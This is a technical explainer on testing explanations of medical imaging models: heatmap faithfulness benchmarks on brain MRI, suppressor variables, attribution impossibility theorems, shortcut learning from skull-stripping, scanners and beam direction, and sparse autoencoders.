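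*Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI* (2022) lists truthfulness and plausibility as separate requirements. It tested sixteen common heatmap methods on two clinical tasks that each used several types of scan, and found that the methods met neither requirement well enough for clinical use.

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced an early test of faithfulness, which they called sanity checks. They replaced a model's trained weights with random ones, or trained a model on shuffled labels, and checked whether the heatmaps changed. A faithful heatmap should change, because the model has. According to Munroe and colleagues, maps from a method called guided backpropagation did not depend on the network's higher layers or on the labels. The plain gradient did not fail in this way. But passing the test does not prove that a heatmap is faithful, since a heatmap can change with the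 model and still mark the wrong place.

### Two accounts of one model

Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, show how much can depend on the choice of method. They trained a network to estimate age from brain scans. Brain diseases tend to make such models overestimate a patient's age, so researchers use heatmaps to look for the damage responsible. The team made heatmaps for 142 people with multiple sclerosis (MS) and for healthy people matched on age, sex, education, income and other characteristics. They kept only the areas marked as raising the estimated age.

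MS often enlarges the ventricles. According to LRP, GradCAM and guided backpropagation, the area around the ventricles contributed more to the age estimate in patients than in healthy people. From these results, a researcher would conclude that the model mistakes MS damage for ageing. According to SmoothGrad, Input × Gradient and DeepLift (which compares the scan with a reference scan), the same area contributed less in patients. From these other results, a researcher would conclude that the model had learned to discount the damage, perhaps because some people in its training data had undiagnosed disease.

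Siegel and colleagues argue that these accounts can't both be true. Two heatmaps can disagree even when both are calculated correctly, because a gradient measures how sensitive the score is to small changes, while LRP divides up the score itself. But a reader who wants to know whether the model treats enlarged ventricles as a sign of age gets opposite answers, and both kinds of map look reasonable. The contradiction also appeared when the team retrained the network from a different random start.

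### Scans with a known answer

To find out which heatmap methods to trust, researchers need to already know which region of the scan matters to the model's prediction. Earlier studies often pasted artificial lesions into scans, but a model might respond to traces of the pasting. Siegel and colleagues instead used unaltered scans from about 45,000 people in UK Biobank, a British research collection, and changed what the model had to predict.

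Brain measurements are correlated, which makes it hard to test heatmaps by training a model to predict the volume of the hippocampus and checking whether the heatmap marks the hippocampus. People with large heads tend to have larger brain structures, and ageing shrinks many regions at once, so a model could estimate the volume of the hippocampus from the ventricles. A heatmap that marked the ventricles might then correctly show what the model relied on.

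The team therefore removed the shared part of each measurement. They took hundreds of measurements of other brain regions, found the main patterns in which these vary together, and used those patterns to predict the target measurement. The model had to predict only the remainder. For instance, if a person's hippocampus measures 4.2 cubic centimetres and the patterns predict 3.9, the corrected target is +0.3. The number of patterns they removed ranged from 15 for the brain stem to 425 for the area of one fold of the cortex. They chose each number by looking at maps of where in the brain the corrected measurement correlated with brightness, which involves some subjective judgement.

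The researchers then blanked out the target region in every scan and trained new models. If the information was only in that region, the new models should fail. They measured performance with R², the share of the variation between people that a model predicts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

| Corrected target | R² with the whole brain | R² with the region blanked out |
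| --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness of the pallidum | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Volume of the caudate | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Volume of the hippocampus | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| Thickness of a fold in the insula | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Volume of the lateral ventricle | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Volume of the brain stem | 0.77 | 0.31 |

So a model needs the target region to make the prediction, except when that region is the brain stem. The blanked area included a margin around the region, which is 20 mm in the main description of the method but 2 mm in the appendix. If the margin was 20 mm, the test would show only that the information lies in or near the region.

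The team trained networks on four groups of tasks:

1. Ten corrected measurements of single regions, such as those above.
2. Two artificial diseases, each defined by a high value for one region and a low value for another. In the first, a "patient" had a large gyrus rectus (a fold at the front of the brain) and a small caudate. The networks were right 83% and 80% of the time, which is only a modest improvement on the 75% they would have got by calling everyone healthy.
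3. The total volume of white matter lesions, which are common in older people and have links to stroke and dementia. Existing software had outlined each person's lesions, so the correct region differed from person to person. Here R² was 0.93.
4. Age. Nobody knows the correct heatmap for this task, so the team compared each person's 17 most highlighted regions with 17 regions that earlier research had linked to ageing. This fourth task tests plausibility.

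### How the methods did

The main score was relevance mass accuracy, the share of the total heat that falls inside the correct region:

relevance mass accuracy = heat inside the region / total heat

If four voxels have heats of 5, 3, 1 and 1 and the first two are in the correct region, the score is 8/10, or 80%. Heat in the wrong place lowers the score, but missing parts of the correct region does not. A map that marked only a single correct voxel would get 100%. Before calculating the score, the team ignored the sign of the heat, blurred each map slightly and kept only the hottest 1% of voxels.

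They also calculated two simpler scores for the single-region tasks. The hit rate is the percentage of people whose map ranked the correct region among the three hottest in the brain. Ranking the regions at random would give a hit rate of about 3%. The false alarm rate is the percentage of people whose map had strong heat more than 2 cm from the correct region, where "strong" means hotter than 99% of the voxels in the region and its margin.

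| Corrected target | Hit rate, GradCAM | Hit rate, SmoothGrad | False alarms, LRP (four sets of rules) | False alarms, SmoothGrad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness of the pallidum | 71% | 99% | 11–45% | 1% |
| Brightness of the putamen | 0% | 99% | 26–48% | 1% |
| Volume of the caudate | 84% | 100% | 29–59% | 0% |
| Volume of the hippocampus | 6% | 99% | 41–72% | 0% |
| Thickness of a fold in the insula | 0% | 99% | 86–99% | 4% |
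| Thickness of the postcentral gyrus | 14% | 100% | 63–86% | 22% |
| Area of the orbital gyrus | 68% | 99% | 23–35% | 5% |
| Area of the gyrus rectus | 61% | 99% | 8–22% | 2% |

SmoothGrad found the right region almost every time. GradCAM never found the putamen, even though it is the most common method in brain imaging according to two reviews that Siegel and colleagues consulted. Its low resolution does not fully explain this, because it still missed the putamen when the team applied it to an earlier layer with a finer grid. At that layer, it found the hippocampus 65% of the time and the caudate only 8%.

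LRP, the second most common method, often marked unrelated regions on both sides of the brain. Many diseases also affect several regions, so a researcher could easily mistake these false patterns for a discovery.

SmoothGrad also located the white matter lesions best, although its maps of individual people were less sharp for lesions than for single regions. The overall pattern was the same when the team repeated the analysis with DenseNet-121, another standard network design.

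These results make SmoothGrad's heatmaps for the MS patients more credible, but don't prove them correct. The tests used different targets from the age model, and LRP did much better than usual on large, high-contrast structures such as the ventricles, which is where the methods' results differed.

### Why photographs gave the opposite ranking

GradCAM and LRP became popular because they seemed to work on photographs. Siegel and colleagues tested the same methods on 7,769 images from ImageNet, using outlines of the main object as the correct regions. The ranking reversed, with GradCAM and LRP scoring well and SmoothGrad doing comparatively badly.

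They think the reason is that photographs and brain scans differ. A photograph usually contains an object with sharp edges and recognisable parts, and the last layers of a network tend to represent whole objects, which suits GradCAM. A white matter lesion is a patch of unusually bright voxels, so a network may detect it in its early layers. LRP's modified rules came partly from choosing the settings that drew the neatest outlines, and in brain scans those rules may favour sharp boundaries between fluid and tissue.

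The test itself may explain part of the reversal. A network may recognise boats partly by the water around them, and a faithful map would then include the water and score worse against an outline of the boat. The brain test is more likely to measure faithfulness, because the team showed that models fail without the target region, while no similar check supports the object outlines.

Siegel and colleagues do not reject LRP altogether. Input × Gradient, which is LRP with its most basic rule, did well on brain scans, so the idea of sharing out the score seems sound. They suspect the modified rules do worse because they favour high-contrast edges, neglect negative contributions, and exaggerate the effects of extreme brightness values. They call for rules designed for brain scans, and regard LRP with its standard settings as provisional until those exist.

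They also acknowledge limits to their study. It covered two types of MRI sequence and didn't test transformers, the network design behind today's language models. The corrected measurements are abstract quantities with no established clinical meaning. Even a faithful heatmap can mark something medically irrelevant if the model relied on it.

### When a faithful heatmap marks healthy tissue

A more awkward problem affects any test that counts heat outside the target region as an error. Suppose a scan gives two measurements:

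x₁ = d + n

x₂ = n

Here d is the disease signal and n is noise unrelated to the disease, such as a scanner that makes everything brighter on some days. The first measurement comes from diseased tissue and the second from healthy tissue nearby. On its own, x₂ contains no information about the disease. But the best possible model is

S = x₁ − x₂ = d

because subtracting x₂ removes the noise exactly. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable.

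The gradients of this model are 1 and −1, so the plain gradient gives the healthy tissue as much heat as the diseased tissue. If d is 2 and n is 5, the measurements are 7 and 5, and Input × Gradient gives 7 and −5. Both heatmaps are faithful, because the model uses x₂ and would output 7 instead of 2 without it. But a doctor who saw the healthy tissue marked might think it was diseased.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derived formulas for what popular methods do in a simple problem of this kind, with two measurements and two classes. Most of the methods gave the suppressor some importance. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already found the same in simulations for a range of methods, including LRP, but noted that the size of the effect in real applications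 is hard to estimate.

Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault in the methods. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) treats it as one, because a method that can't distinguish suppressors from real signs of disease can't answer causal questions. In the example, changing x₂ would change the model's output but not the patient's disease. But a heatmap that hid x₂ would misrepresent the model. An engineer checking whether the model will work on a new scanner would want to know about x₂.

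For models that are simple weighted sums, both needs can be met with two separate calculations. A study of speech signals in the brain, *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings*, gives the formula for a correction that Haufe and colleagues devised. For a model with one output, it multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the measurements (a table of how much each one varies and how much they vary together) and divides by the variance of the output. If d has variance 1 and n has variance 4, the result for the model x₁ − x₂ is

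(5 × 1 + 4 × (−1), 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) / 1 = (1, 0)

The weights (1, −1) describe what the model uses, and the corrected values (1, 0) describe where the disease signal is. No single heatmap can show both. A deep network is harder to interpret because it doesn't have one fixed set of weights connecting the voxels to the output.

Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that suppressors also complicate their results. Their corrected target is the part of a measurement that the rest of the brain doesn't predict, so an accurate model has to compare the target region with the rest of the brain. Some of the heat that LRP put outside the target region might therefore be faithful, and some of SmoothGrad's success might come from leaving that heat out. Blanking out the target region can't rule this out, because a suppressor is useless on its own. Siegel and colleagues reply that in medicine a heatmap should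 give priority to regions directly related to the target. That preference is reasonable, but a heatmap can satisfy it without being faithful. The case against GradCAM is stronger, because it often missed regions that the model needed to make its predictions.

### Is a stable heatmap a faithful one?

Building a test with a known answer takes a lot of work, so researchers would like a score they can calculate for any model. *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026), published in *Medical Image Analysis*, compared seven such scores. It applied eight heatmap methods to brain scans from UK Biobank and from ADNI, a collection for Alzheimer's research, across two tasks and several network designs. It checked whether heatmaps with better scores agreed more closely with three kinds of clinical evidence: voxel-by-voxel comparisons of brain tissue, the volumes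 of brain regions, and the judgement of expert radiologists.

Many widely used scores had almost no relation to the clinical evidence, and often depended more on the network's design than on the heatmap method. The only score that did well throughout was robustness, which measures how similar the heatmaps remain when researchers retrain the same network from different random starting weights.

Robustness takes little computation to measure and is probably useful for discarding bad methods. If heatmaps change completely after retraining while the predictions stay the same, a researcher shouldn't base a claim about the brain on one of them. However, all three kinds of clinical evidence can only show that a heatmap is plausible, not that it is faithful to what the model relied on.

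Stable heatmaps that are not faithful are easy to construct. A program that outlined the ventricles in every scan without using the model would produce perfectly stable heatmaps, and they might agree well with clinical evidence about ageing. Faithful heatmaps can also be unstable. The left and right hippocampus usually shrink together in Alzheimer's disease, so one trained network might rely on the left and another on the right, and faithful heatmaps of the two networks would differ.

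The results from the MS patients are a real example. The two groups of methods gave opposite results for the ventricles, and both results persisted after retraining. If they can't both be true, at least one is wrong even though it is stable.

Agreement between methods is weak evidence for similar reasons. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) compared Input × Gradient with Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline picture (often a blank one) to the real one, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two pictures. The two methods' heatmaps had correlations of about 0.96 or higher. But both methods scale the gradient by the size of the input, so they are likely to agree whether or not they are right. In one case, the plain gradient had a correlation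 of −0.35 with Integrated Gradients for the same model. The study therefore treats the agreement as consistency between related methods, not as proof that the heatmaps are faithful.

### What the impossibility theorem covers

Some people take a theorem by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, as proof that heatmaps can't work. The theorem is narrower than that. It applies to methods with two properties:

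- Completeness: the heats add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for a baseline.
- Linearity: if the model simply adds up separate functions of each input, then each input gets the same heat as it would if its own function were the whole model.

Integrated Gradients has both properties. So does SHAP, a popular method based on how much the output changes when each input is added to different combinations of the others. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or GradCAM, because their heat values don't have to add up to any set total. It also doesn't cover LRP, which divides the score among the inputs without comparing it with a baseline.

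Complete methods can assign the same heat to two models that respond in opposite ways to a small change in the input. Suppose each model has a single input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. Model A outputs whatever its input is. Model B's output rises from 0 to 2 as the input goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to 1 as the input reaches 1. Both models go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input, so completeness forces the heat to be 1 in both cases. But a small increase in the actual input would raise the output of A and lower the output of B. The plain gradient at the actual input distinguishes the models, because it is 1 for A and −2 for B.

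Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general version. A user looks at the heat of one input and tries to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves nearby, such as "rising" and "falling", or "sensitive to this input" and "not sensitive". For any rule the user might follow,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity and specificity are the rule's worst-case chances of being right when the first or second description is true. A user who tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, and no rule can improve on that trade-off.

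The theorem requires that the baseline extend beyond the small neighbourhood the user is asking about, which it nearly always does, and that the models be flexible enough to represent curves, as ordinary neural networks are. For a model that is a simple weighted sum, the methods give correct answers. The theorem also describes the worst case, so the methods may be more reliable on the networks people actually train. It doesn't show that these networks are too complex to understand, since the problem arises even with models as simple as A and B, because one number can't describe a curve.

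To test this in practice, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on tables of data, such as credit applications, but on images every method performed close to random guessing.

This is consistent with SmoothGrad's success on brain scans, because a heatmap can be unreliable about individual pixels and still be right about a region that contains thousands of them. Bilodeau and colleagues asked what would happen if someone changed a single pixel by up to a tenth of its range, while Siegel and colleagues asked which region of the brain was hottest on the map after blurring.

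Users can find out how a model responds to a change by making that change and running the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten pixels, about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, as long as the model's output can't change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so nobody could test every combination of the millions of voxels in a brain scan. Testing a few dozen regions one at a time is feasible, but Munroe and colleagues warn that a brain with a region blanked out is unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone.

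## How is a model caught being right for the wrong reason?

Researchers can also find out what a model relies on by changing the images and measuring how its answers change. They mostly use this to look for shortcuts, features that predict the right answer in the available data for reasons unrelated to the task. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) mentions a model that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photographs. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues. Testing the model on more photographs from the same collection wouldn't expose the shortcut, because those have the tag too.

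Researchers guess which cue the model relies on, make versions of the images that lack it or contain little else, and compare accuracy. They can either run the existing model on the altered images or train a new one on them, and the results mean different things. Suppose a horse classifier labels 95% of photographs correctly, but only 60% after someone paints over the tag. The model probably relied on the tag, although the painted patch may also have caused errors. If a new model trained on the painted photographs gets 94%, then horses are recognisable without the tag, but the first model may still have relied on it.

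### Removing the skull from Alzheimer's scans

Models that detect Alzheimer's disease from MRI often look very accurate. About three-quarters of the studies in *Review of deep learning models for Alzheimer's disease detection* reported accuracy above 90%, but most of the near-perfect results came from small datasets from a single site and were not tested on outside data.

Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, investigated what such models use. They suspected that the models were learning a shortcut from skull-stripping, a routine step in which software deletes everything outside the brain before the model processes the scan. From the ADNI collection they took 990 scans of 159 Alzheimer's patients and 990 scans of 201 healthy people matched for age and sex. No one's scans appeared in both the training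 and the test data.

They then made eight versions of every scan, four showing the whole head and four showing only the brain. In each group, one version was an ordinary grey picture and three were pure black and white. To make each black-and-white version, the team chose a cut-off, such as 13.75% of the typical brightness of white matter, and turned every brighter voxel white and the rest black. At the lowest cut-off, a brain-only scan is close to a silhouette. Higher cut-offs turn more of the inside black, which brings out the ventricles and eventually the hippocampus.

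The team trained the same small network up to 30 times on each version, varying the random start and the division of the data. They also tested the trained networks on their own Austrian scans. The average accuracies were:

| Version of the scan | ADNI | Austrian scans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole head, grey | 71% | 72% |
| Whole head, black and white, 13.75% cut-off | 63% | 53% |
| Whole head, black and white, 27.5% cut-off | 73% | 52% |
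| Whole head, black and white, 41.25% cut-off | 78% | 70% |
| Skull-stripped, grey | 82% | 73% |
| Skull-stripped, black and white, 13.75% cut-off | 78% | 58% |
| Skull-stripped, black and white, 27.5% cut-off | 80% | 52% |
| Skull-stripped, black and white, 41.25% cut-off | 82% | 68% |

On ADNI, removing the skull raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Removing all the shades of grey from the skull-stripped scans then lowered accuracy by less than 4 points, about as much as it varied between training runs. So a network can do nearly as well without the subtle differences between grey and white matter. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that their networks took a shortcut, relying mainly on the volume and shape of the brain, and especially on its outline, which skull-stripping had turned into a sharp edge against a black background.

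Their heatmaps are consistent with this, since most of the heat lay along the edge of the brain. But the team made them with one of the modified LRP rules, which did poorly in Siegel and colleagues' tests and may favour high-contrast edges. The heatmaps might therefore highlight the outline whether or not the network used it.

The accuracy figures are better evidence because they don't depend on a heatmap. But each figure comes from networks trained on one version of the scans, so although shape alone is enough to reach about 80%, a network trained on grey scans could have reached 82% in another way.

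### Is the outline of the brain really a shortcut?

Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and doctors already use measurements of brain volume to help diagnose it. The team's software had warped every brain towards a standard shape, but this does not fully remove the effects of shrinkage. A model that detects shrinkage has therefore found a real sign of disease, even if not one specific to Alzheimer's. The outline is a shortcut only to the extent that it reflects something other than shrinkage, such as errors in where the software cut.

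Skull-stripping also can't fully explain the higher accuracy. Networks trained on black-and-white scans of the whole head, skull included, reached 78% at the highest cut-off, compared with 71% for networks trained on the grey originals. Turning a picture black and white can only remove information, so the grey scans must have contained whatever the better networks used, but the networks trained on the grey scans didn't learn to use it. Part of the gap between 71% and 82% may therefore reflect how easily this particular design learns from each kind of picture, especially as the team had tuned the design on skull-stripped grey scans.

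The Austrian results further support the team's suspicion. Accuracy on grey skull-stripped scans fell from 82% to 73%, and the advantage over whole-head scans almost disappeared. Two of the black-and-white skull-stripped versions did little better than guessing. If the outline recorded only real shrinkage, it should have been nearly as useful for these patients. The team found that skull-stripping had changed the apparent size of the Austrian brains relative to those in ADNI, by different amounts in patients and healthy people.

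However, accuracy fell just as far, from 73% to 52%, for one set of whole-head scans, which had no skull-stripping. The Austrian patients and healthy people also came from two separate studies, which may have differed in other ways. The outline was probably partly a shortcut and partly a real sign of disease, and these experiments can't separate the two. Running the same trained network on two versions of the same scans, each stripped with different software, would help separate them.

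### Scanners and hospitals

A scanner effect is easier to identify as a shortcut, because the make of the scanner has nothing to do with whether a patient is ill. Scans contain a lot of information about where they came from. In *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, networks identified with 85% accuracy which of 41 sites had produced a brain scan, and did equally well after software had evened out differences in brightness. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, shrank brain scans to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels. A simple classifier still identified which of six sites they came from, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.33 at telling men from women.

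This becomes a problem when some scanners are used on sicker patients than others. In *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026) studied models that judge the severity of liver scarring from MRI, using 460 examinations from three scanners. Cirrhosis, the most severe stage, accounted for 38% of the examinations on one scanner and 61% on another, so a model could improve its guesses just by recognising the scanner.

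Researchers commonly mix the examinations from all scanners, train a model on most of them and test it on the rest. Pritha and colleagues compared this with training on two scanners and testing on the third. One of their models, a random forest, combined the votes of many simple decision trees using 198 measurements of each liver. On the third scanner, its area under the curve for cirrhosis was 0.726 with mixed training and 0.171 when it had trained only on the other two. Guessing would give 0.5, so the forest trained on two scanners usually rated patients without cirrhosis as more likely to have it than patients who did.

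The team traced this to a mistake in their own software. In 115 examinations, the program that cropped the scan had missed the liver completely, and nearly all the measurements had defaulted to zero. On the first two scanners, 74 of the 93 affected patients had cirrhosis, so a row of zeros usually meant cirrhosis. On the third scanner, none of the 22 affected patients had it. Mixed training had hidden the problem because the forest could learn from the third scanner's affected examinations too. After the team corrected the cropping, the forest scored 0.568 with mixed training and 0.519 without the third scanner, which is close to guessing.

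Even with the software fixed, the models did worse on new scanners. Pritha and colleagues measured this with a concordance index, the chance that a model gives the higher score to the sicker of two patients examined on the same scanner. A neural network's index fell from 0.750 with mixed training to 0.646 on scanners it had not trained on, and the forest's fell from 0.723 to 0.561. A researcher who had used only mixed training would have thought the two models were about equally good.

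The team also deliberately corrupted some of the data in 24 ways. The forest's index under mixed training never changed by more than 0.013, but on the held-out scanner it fell by as much as 0.090. These results come from a single collection, and the third scanner contributed only 73 examinations. The researchers had also used that scanner to check their models during development, so it was not a fully independent test.

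Removing information about the scanner from a model often doesn't make it work better on new data. In *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, Luu and Tuchinov (2026) tested eight ways of turning brain scans into lists of numbers, most of them pretrained networks, on 17 public collections. A simple classifier using those numbers could recognise the type of MRI sequence within each collection, but usually not in a collection it hadn't trained on. Luu and Tuchinov tried four methods of removing the information about which collection a scan came from, and none made the classifier work better on new collections.

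They found that the networks represented the same difference in different ways. Suppose a network describes each scan with two numbers. T2 scans have a higher first number than T1 scans in one collection, and a higher second number in another. A rule learned on the first collection will fail on the second, even after someone subtracts each collection's average.

Finding information about the scanner in a model doesn't show that the information affects its diagnoses. The same is true of patients' self-reported race, which networks can extract from X-rays. The scanner information may not even come from training, since Rahbar could identify the site just as well from the output of an untrained network. Testing the model on a scanner left out of its training data measures whether it still works, which is what matters in practice.

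### Changing one thing about a patient's picture

Deleting the skull or blanking out a region produces a picture unlike any real scan. A counterfactual image is a patient's scan edited to show what it would have looked like if one thing had been different, and it should still look real.

Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, built a model for this called RadCF, which works in three steps:

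1. It takes a real X-ray and a few recorded facts, such as the patient's age and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. From these it works backwards to a set of numbers that stands for everything else about the picture.
2. The user changes one of the facts, and the other numbers stay the same.
3. The model generates the picture again.

The researchers used it to look for a plausible shortcut. Patients with fluid around the lungs are often too ill to stand, so radiographers X-ray them lying down, with the beam going from front to back. A model might use the beam direction as a sign of fluid. The team trained ten models to detect fluid, each on data in which fluid and beam direction were artificially linked to a different degree. Then they changed only the beam direction and counted how often each model changed its diagnosis.

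The diagnosis changed for 11% of the pictures when there was no artificial link and for 47% when the link was strongest. The area under the curve on real X-rays stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten models, so the problem was hard to detect from the usual accuracy score. Adding edited X-rays to the training data, with the direction reversed, kept the share of changed diagnoses at about 12% even with the strongest link.

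The 11% suggests that the edits are imperfect or that even an unbiased model is somewhat sensitive to the direction. There is some evidence that the edits disturb the signs of fluid. A separate network's readings of the edited pictures matched the patient's original fluid status 73% of the time when RadCF had changed the direction, compared with 81% when it had changed the sex and 83% when it had changed the age. The method also assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both the recorded facts and the picture. Xing and colleagues say that real data probably violate this assumption and that nobody can test it from the data alone.

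Researchers can also test a model by erasing the part of the image it is supposed to use. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) applied this test to models that answer questions about medical images in words. If a model's answer about a lesion stays the same after researchers erase the lesion, the answer did not depend on it.

### Cues that nobody suspects

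All these experimenters had some idea of where to look. An engineer checking a new model may have none, and might hope that a heatmap or another explanation will reveal the problem. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations do this by planting shortcuts. They took hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to every training picture of one class, and then trained models on the pictures.

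To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, the researchers took pictures that the model assigned to other classes, added the cue, and counted how often the model switched to the class linked to the cue. They treated a model as faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

When the researchers gave the faulty models pictures with the tag, the heatmaps usually marked it. But heatmaps of normal models often marked the tag too, even though those models ignored it. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blurred background. An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may also look only at pictures without it, where heatmaps can't mark it.

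The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw one of three kinds of explanation: a SmoothGrad heatmap, a list of the training pictures that had most influenced the prediction, or a score for how much the model depended on various named concepts. The median ratings for the faulty models were:

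| Explanation | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about possible shortcuts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

People rejected the faulty models only when they knew about the possible shortcuts and had the concept scores. The explanations had some effect on people who hadn't been warned, who rated the faulty models 3 with an explanation and 4 without one. But a 3 is neutral and wouldn't keep a faulty model out of a hospital.

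*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argued in reply that some explanations may detect unsuspected shortcuts, and proposed a way to measure how well each explanation method does so. Researchers have since tried to automate the search. Without automation, as *RoentMod* (2025) points out, experts have to look through large sets of heatmaps by hand.

The clearest recent success is with audio models. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five misleading sounds in training data, and the models learned four of them as shortcuts. An automatic search for recurring themes in the explanations correctly named three of the four, but described the other, wind, only as "a continuous sound". It reported no shortcuts in models that had none. In medical imaging, *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal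 models* (2026) ranked a list of concepts by how much a model used them to tell normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the top concepts was "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. These show that a doctor already thought the patient was ill, but they are not signs of disease in the lungs.

*UNMASK* (2026) checks models that classify text. It starts with a list of possible cues and finds examples where a cue suggests the wrong answer. If the model gives that answer unusually often, the software edits the text to test whether the cue is responsible.

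These tools reduce the need for a lucky guess, but they can find only certain kinds of cue. A ranking needs the right concept to be on its list, and UNMASK needs some examples in which the cue and the correct answer disagree. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy, an older tool that groups heatmaps so that unusual strategies stand out. It worked poorly when features were complex or when very few examples went against the shortcut, which is when a model is most likely to learn the shortcut.

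Researchers can answer a specific question about what causes a model's outputs without fully understanding the model. Xing and colleagues could measure how often the direction of the beam changed a diagnosis without knowing what any of the weights did, but they had to think of the direction first. A broader test can sometimes reveal a problem nobody has guessed. Pritha and colleagues did not know that their software was missing the liver. They asked only whether their models would work on a new scanner, and the terrible result led them to the mistake. They were lucky that the mistake affected the scanners differently. If failures to find the liver had been equally good signs of cirrhosis on all three scanners, the forest would have passed the test.

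## Can the concepts inside an imaging model be read directly?

If researchers had a list of the concepts a model responds to, they could look through it for shortcuts such as "patient lying down" or "scanner made by company A" without guessing them first. They could start by showing the model many scans and noting which ones make each unit respond most. This works for some units, but others respond to a mixture of unrelated things.

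### Why one unit can respond to unrelated things

A feature is a pattern inside a model that responds to one recognisable property of the input. The leading explanation for units that respond to several unrelated properties is superposition, the hypothesis that models represent more features than they have units by using a different combination of units for each feature.

Suppose an X-ray model has to keep track of pacemakers, fluid and fractures with only two units. It could use these patterns of activity:

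- Pacemaker: (1, 0)
- Fluid: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Fracture: (−0.5, −0.87)

An X-ray that shows only a pacemaker produces the activity (1, 0). A later layer can measure each feature by multiplying each number in the activity by the matching number in that feature's pattern and adding the results. This gives 1 for the pacemaker and −0.5 each for fluid and fractures, and setting negative values to zero leaves only the pacemaker. But neither unit represents a single feature, because the first responds to all three and the second rises for fluid and falls for fractures.

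Sharing makes features interfere with each other. If an X-ray shows a pacemaker and fluid, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and the later layer measures both at half strength. If it shows all three features, their patterns cancel to (0, 0), the same activity as when it shows none of them. So sharing works well only when features seldom occur together.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed this in tiny networks that had to store five features in two numbers. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with their patterns arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Larger networks have room for many more features, because the number of patterns that barely interfere with each other can grow exponentially with the number of units.

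If a model has more features than units, some features must share units, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out. But it's hard to know how many features a real model has. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and in 2026 some researchers argued that single neurons are mostly understandable after all.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

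A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the sharing. It rewrites the activity of one layer as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each input it goes through four steps:

1. Encode: multiply the activity h by a table of weights to get one number per feature.
2. Select: set most of these numbers to zero, for example by dropping the negative ones or keeping only the k largest.
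3. Decode: multiply each remaining number by its feature's pattern and add the results to get a rebuilt activity, ĥ.
4. Penalise: calculate a loss, which is higher when ĥ differs from h and when many features are active.

In symbols,

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(z)

Here z is the list of features, σ is the selection step, and the W and b terms are settings that training adjusts. S(z) is either the total size or the number of active features, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Versions that keep only the k largest values in z can leave the penalty out.

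If the three patterns above are the weights for both encoding and decoding, an activity of (2, 0.2) is encoded as 2 for the pacemaker, −0.83 for fluid and −1.17 for a fracture. Only the positive value is kept, so the rebuilt activity is (2, 0) and the squared error is 0.04. If λ is 0.1 and S counts active features, the loss is 0.04 + 0.1 = 0.14. A pacemaker at 2.12 plus fluid at 0.23 would rebuild the activity almost perfectly, but its two active features would bring the loss to about 0.2, so the slightly less accurate description with one feature has the lower loss.

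Nobody specifies which concepts the autoencoder should find, so its features have no names at first. Researchers call every entry in the list a feature, even if nobody can name it.

### Features for organs and chest diseases

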